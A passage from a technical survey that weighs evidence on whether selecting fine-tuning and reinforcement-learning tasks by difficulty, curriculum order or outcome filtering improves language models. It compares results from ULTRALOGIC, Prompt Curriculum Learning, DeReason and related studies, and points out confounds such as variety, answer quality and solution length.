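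*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides much of the setup for such a test, though it was designed for another purpose. Four AI agents designed fine-tuning data for the same 35-billion-parameter learner, with the same training service, evaluator and budget. Only the data and a few permitted training settings could vary. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the learner's score rose from 1.1% to between 5.6% and 20.2%, depending on the agent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, training designed by two of the four agents lowered the learner's score from 61% to 56% and 52%.

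The median search cost $62.51 in training and sampling charges and produced four or five trained models, so a fine-tuning test with several difficulty groups and repeated runs would be affordable. The repeats would be necessary because scores moved by 3.9 points on average when Meng and colleagues evaluated the selected models again on the same tasks. Many of the gains that studies attribute to difficulty are no larger than that.

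### Three bands from one puzzle generator

*ULTRALOGIC* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. For each type of logic puzzle, one program generates the details of a puzzle at a requested difficulty level and another computes its answer. An automated loop adjusts the first program until strong open models solve level 1 nearly always, level 5 about half the time and level 10 almost never. The ten levels are therefore based on the measured solve rates of those models, not the learner's.

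The difficulty experiment used 50 types of puzzle to make three sets of 10,000 puzzles each: easy (levels 1 to 4), medium (4 to 7) and hard (7 to 10). Two learners trained on each set with GRPO, making 16 attempts per puzzle in each of two passes. The table gives the average score over six outside tests of mathematics and reasoning, calculated from the individual test results.

| Learner | Before training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
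|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 51.6 | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.9 | 56.8 | 59.7 | 57.8 |

The smaller model scored highest on all six tests after training on the easy puzzles, and the larger one did so after training on the medium puzzles. Liu and colleagues call this "difficulty matching". Based on the scores during training, they estimate that models generally learn best from puzzles they solve 40% to 60% of the time.

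The consistency across tests is good evidence that the right band depends on the learner. The evidence for the 40% to 60% range is weaker, because it comes from two learners and three broad bands. The experiment also has no random arm. A mixture of all ten levels might have done as well as the best band, and the developer would not have needed to find that band first. Trying all three bands takes a lot of compute, since one run took 64 GPUs about 120 hours for the smaller model and 300 hours for the larger.

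Faulty puzzles may also have made the hard set less effective. Liu and colleagues report that training collapsed whenever even one to three of the 50 puzzle types contained a logic error. In their final check, a strong model must solve more than 90% of samples from levels 1 to 3. This check would miss an error that appears only at higher levels. The low solve rate at level 10 would not reveal the error either, because strong models are supposed to fail at that level.

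### Choosing half-solved problems as training goes on

*Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a target solve rate of one half. Its method avoids most of the computation needed for calibration by training a small value model alongside the learner to predict the share of attempts at each problem that the learner will get right.

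According to notes on the paper from the website Papernotes, the value model scores 2,048 candidate problems at each training step, and the learner trains on the 512 with predicted solve rates closest to 50%, making 16 attempts at each. Those attempts then update the value model, so calibration needs no extra attempts. Finding problems the learner solves about half the time was 12.1 times faster this way than by running the learner on the candidates for one maths collection, and 16.9 times faster for another.

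The predictions are only about as accurate as estimating the solve rate from three real attempts. For a problem with a 50% solve rate, such an estimate is typically off by 29 percentage points, so the method evidently works without precise measurements.

On MATH, a collection of competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter learner peaked at 83.4% after 14.0 hours with the method and at 83.0% after 29.2 hours with ordinary GRPO. On a larger collection, an 8-billion-parameter learner averaged 52.0% after 41.8 hours with the method, while a competing method that finds useful problems by attempting them took 69.5 hours to reach 51.5%. The differences in accuracy are too small to mean much. The time savings are large, but time to peak is a noisy measure because one lucky evaluation can decide where the peak falls.

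The most relevant experiment varied only the target success rate. Accuracy was highest at a target of 50% and fell as the target moved away from it in either direction, as the variance calculation for group-relative training predicts.

Gao and colleagues' method saves time, but it does not reduce the number of problems a developer has to collect, because it skips three-quarters of the candidates at every step and works better with a large pool. All their experiments use mathematics without tools.

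*Actor-Curator* (2026) ran the method as a baseline on a 3-billion-parameter model, and its own selector, which learns from how much the learner improves, did better. The paper scored each method by its best result in the first 100 steps, which favours methods that start quickly. Two other maths methods change more than the choice of problems. *CurES* (Zeng, 2026) beat GRPO by 3.3 and 4.8 points with two sizes of learner, but also varied the number of attempts per problem. Sun, Guo and colleagues matched their baseline with 41.2% fewer attempts by combining new ways of choosing problems and using the attempts.

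Some support for agents comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid over many moves. *RAGEN-2* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on it and found that keeping the groups of attempts with the highest reward variance consistently improved the success rate, though filtering more aggressively did not always help. Attempts can be filtered only after the learner has made them, so this method doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed for each round of filtering.

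### Easy problems for imitation, hard ones for reinforcement

Difficulty can also determine how the learner trains on each task. *DeReason* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to rate science and maths problems from 1 (direct recall) to 5 (eight or more steps of reasoning). The learner, Qwen3-4B-Base, is the version of that model without instruction training. It first had supervised fine-tuning on problems rated 1 to 3, with answers written by Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and then GRPO on problems rated 4 or 5.

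On average over four tests, the learner scored 27.9% before training, 37.6% after reinforcement learning alone and 41.8% after fine-tuning alone. It scored 42.9% after fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on randomly chosen problems, and 43.8% when the problems were split by difficulty instead.

The last two figures test the effect of difficulty, and they differ by only 0.9 points. More than half of that difference comes from GPQA Diamond, where the gain of 2.2 points is about four questions out of 198. Difficulty is also confounded with subject, because maths makes up 78% of the problems rated 4 and 96% of those rated 5. The difficulty split therefore gave reinforcement learning mostly maths, while the random split gave it a broader mixture. On a second collection of problems, the difficulty split beat fine-tuning alone by 1.9 points, but Hu and colleagues did not try a random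 split there.

### Where random, unfiltered or hard-only data did as well

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found no advantage for tasks of middling difficulty, or none for calibration at all.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (*Hard Examples Are All You Need*, 2025) had each untrained model attempt every problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, five times. They then trained each model with GRPO on the easiest tenth of the problems, the hardest tenth, the tenth nearest the median, or a random tenth. The number of problems, attempts and training steps was the same for all four subsets. The table shows the gain in accuracy in percentage points.

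| Learner | Easiest | Medium | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

Training on the hardest problems gave the best results for every learner, and random problems beat medium ones for three of the four. These results do not necessarily refute the target of a 50% solve rate, because "medium" here means the middle of the pool. A model that already solves most grade-school problems may solve the median problem nearly 100% of the time, and the hardest tenth may contain most of the problems it solves about half the time. The hardest problems also produced the most mixed-outcome groups during training. For Qwen3-4B, 34% of groups were mixed with the hardest problems, compared with 25% for medium and 4% for easy.

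The result agrees with the theory about why groups matter but contradicts the simple advice to pick from the middle of a dataset. The hardest problems beat random ones by nearly five points for the two Qwen models but by only about one point for Phi-4 and Llama, and a one-point gap could easily be chance on a test of about 1,300 problems. Choosing the hardest tenth took 50 trial attempts for each problem kept. Scoring those attempts also requires the correct answer to every problem in the pool. The method therefore doesn't reduce the number of answers that have to be written, although Pikus and colleagues set out to make better use of a limited budget for writing them.

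Two of their other findings rest on little data. Hard-only training also performed better on a task of tracking objects as people swap them, but each learner trained on only about 12 problems. The claim that hard-only training helps on much harder mathematics is based on 15 competition questions, of which the model solved six instead of five.

In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) varied the order of the training problems. Programs generated the arithmetic and logic problems, and the number of reasoning steps, facts or characters set each problem's difficulty. The researchers compared uniform random sampling with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, using the same number of training updates for each. They tried both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, then tested the models on problems harder than any in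 training.

No schedule consistently beat random sampling. In one arithmetic task, Llama 3.2 1B was trained on problems of up to five steps. Its accuracy on problems of eleven or more steps was 3% before training, 27% after random sampling and 28% after the easy-to-hard schedule. Mordig and colleagues note that a schedule might still speed up learning without changing the final score. Their study also didn't test leaving tasks out, since the schedules only reordered them.

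A theoretical result suggests why order made so little difference. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that training in stages saves samples only if all the stages together are no harder than the final task is for the untrained learner. For example, stages would save a lot if a learner needed 10,000 attempts for one success on the office furniture task but could pass through five easier versions at 100 attempts each. A learner that already succeeds occasionally has little to gain from them. In the arithmetic tasks, even Llama 3.2 1B solved at least 4% of the hardest training problems before training.

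*Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (Ding and Ye, 2026) found that the best order for training examples depends on the task. Ding and Ye fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same amount of training under each schedule. On Sudoku, easy-to-hard ordering scored 20.5% and random sampling 16.4%. On programming problems, random sampling scored higher, at 60.7% against 58.0% for easy-to-hard. On synthetic maths problems, both scored about 35%, and a half-and-half mixture of the two schedules scored 39.0%.

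They explain the pattern by how far training on one level helps another. If gᵢ is the gradient on tasks of level i, the relative transfer from level j to level i is

Re(i, j) = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (gᵢ · gᵢ).

A value of 1 means that a training step on level j lowers the loss on level i as much as a step on level i would. Zero means the step has no effect on that loss, and a negative value means it raises the loss. Training on hard Sudoku puzzles also helped with the easy ones, so the learner could move on to hard puzzles without getting worse at easy ones. On the other two tasks the transfer was much weaker, and the learner needed to keep practising the lower levels. A schedule that adjusted the mixture of levels to the measured transfer beat the best fixed schedule by 2.6, 3.8 and 1.2 points.

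In the shop, a developer could use the same measure to decide whether to drop the easy version of the duplicate-order task, which gives the order number. If practice on the missing-number version also lowers the loss on the easy one, the easy one is redundant. If not, a rule that keeps only half-solved tasks may let the learner forget how to do simple ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns of such forgetting under a fixed order. It found that sampling all levels equally was a strong baseline, although its own schedule did better. *LLM Complexity* (2026) also found that an easy-to-hard order worked better than a random one when a model rated each problem's complexity.

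Difficulty filters can also hurt performance outside the field they come from. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) trained a model to find the object in an image that fits a person's stated intention. Filters that had worked for reasoning problems, such as keeping only the examples the model failed, did worse than random selection (61.7% against 64.5% at training step 500). The paper's own filter gave less weight to hard examples and removed those on which every attempt failed.

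For agents, the contrary evidence comes from filtering trajectories by outcome, which indirectly changes difficulty because successful attempts come mostly from easier tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic command-line trajectories. The model solved 12.4% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 when trained without a filter, 6.7% when trained on only finished trajectories, and 5.1% when trained on only successful ones. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so these scores amount to about 11, 6 and 4 or 5 tasks. Filtering discarded more than half the data, and the survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) points out that it can also remove examples of agents recovering from mistakes.

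Other agent studies found instead that filtering helped. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), 3,500 verified trajectories on harder tasks scored 55.4, compared with 53.2 for all 7,100, but filtering made almost no difference on simpler tasks. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) got its best result by training only on trajectories that beat a reference program. Whether a filter helps probably depends on how much data it leaves and how bad the rejected trajectories are.

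### What each comparison held fixed

The table covers the main methods in the preceding sections as well as those above.

| Comparison | Held fixed | What else differed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (AgentFrontier): filtered or random questions | Learner, pool of questions, number of trajectories | Possibly the share of wrong answers | Agents with tools |
| *GRADS*: four generators | Learner, training steps, test | Style and length of examples; the test resembled one training set | Agents with search |
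| GenEnv: adapting simulator or fixed data from Gemini | Learner, original tasks | Generator and number of generated tasks | Agents, mostly one step at a time |
| SynCo: trained or frozen generator | Learner, starting generator, training steps | Possibly quality and variety of problems | Single-turn maths |
| Kulikov and colleagues (Autodata): repeated or single prompting | Learner, number of examples, final quality check | Type of question, cost of making it | Single-turn questions |
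| Liu and colleagues (UltraLogic): three bands | Learner, generator, number of puzzles and attempts | Possibly the share of faulty puzzles | Single-turn puzzles |
| Gao and colleagues: half-solved or unselected problems | Learner, problem collection | Possibly the mix of topics | Single-turn maths |
| Hu and colleagues (DeReason): split by difficulty or at random | Learner, problem collection, training stages | Subject, since hard problems were mostly maths | Single-turn science and maths |
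| Pikus and colleagues: four ways to pick a tenth | Learner, pool, number of problems and attempts | Possibly the variety within each tenth | Single-turn maths and object tracking |
| Mordig and colleagues: order of tasks | Learner, generator, training updates | Little besides order | Single-turn arithmetic and logic |

Every comparison on agents changed, or may have changed, something besides difficulty. The comparisons that came closest to changing only difficulty used problems that a model answers in one turn, without tools.

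### Other gains that can pass for difficulty

Filtering tasks for difficulty usually makes their stored answers more accurate too. A rule that keeps a task when a weak solver fails and a strong one succeeds also removes most tasks with wrong stored answers. Liu and colleagues found that a few faulty puzzle types can make training collapse, so removing the faults could prevent a collapse even if the remaining tasks were no better matched to the learner. Kulikov and colleagues put both of their datasets through the same quality check, but only the questions from the loop also had to be solvable by the strong model. A fair comparison would apply that requirement to the ordinary questions as well.

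*Meta-Task* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter agent performed better when trained on 3,221 strictly filtered command-line trajectories than on 5,004 that had only passed execution tests. The filter removed tasks with hints in the code comments, tasks with files that gave away the expected output, and very short trajectories. The remaining tasks were harder, but they were also less prone to shortcuts and had longer solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

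Variety can have the same effect. In the GSM8K experiment, random problems beat medium ones for Qwen3-14B by more than ten points, although the two sets produced almost the same share of mixed-outcome groups, 18.4% and 18.9%. The random set's wider range of problems is a likely reason. Variety can also favour a calibrated set. Kulikov and colleagues' loop prompted for a new angle each time a question failed, so its questions may have been more varied than those from a single prompt. A developer who selects half-solved shop tasks could test for this by giving the random set the same proportions of refunds, cancellations and address changes as the selected set.

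In fine-tuning, the source of the answers also matters. Harder tasks often need a stronger model, so the learner may improve because it imitates a better teacher. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, replacing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a small teacher's answers to the same problems added 4.2 points, over four times the gain from splitting by difficulty. Meng and colleagues controlled for this by having Claude Opus 4.8 write the example solutions for every dataset.

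Harder tasks also have longer solutions, which give the learner more text. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) used length as a proxy for difficulty and compared the 4,000 longest solutions in a collection with the 4,000 shortest. The longest ones trained better models, which the paper takes as a sign that hard problems are more informative. But they also contained many more tokens, some of them in redundant steps, so the two sets did not provide equal amounts of training. Matching the number of tokens in each set would show how much of the advantage remains.
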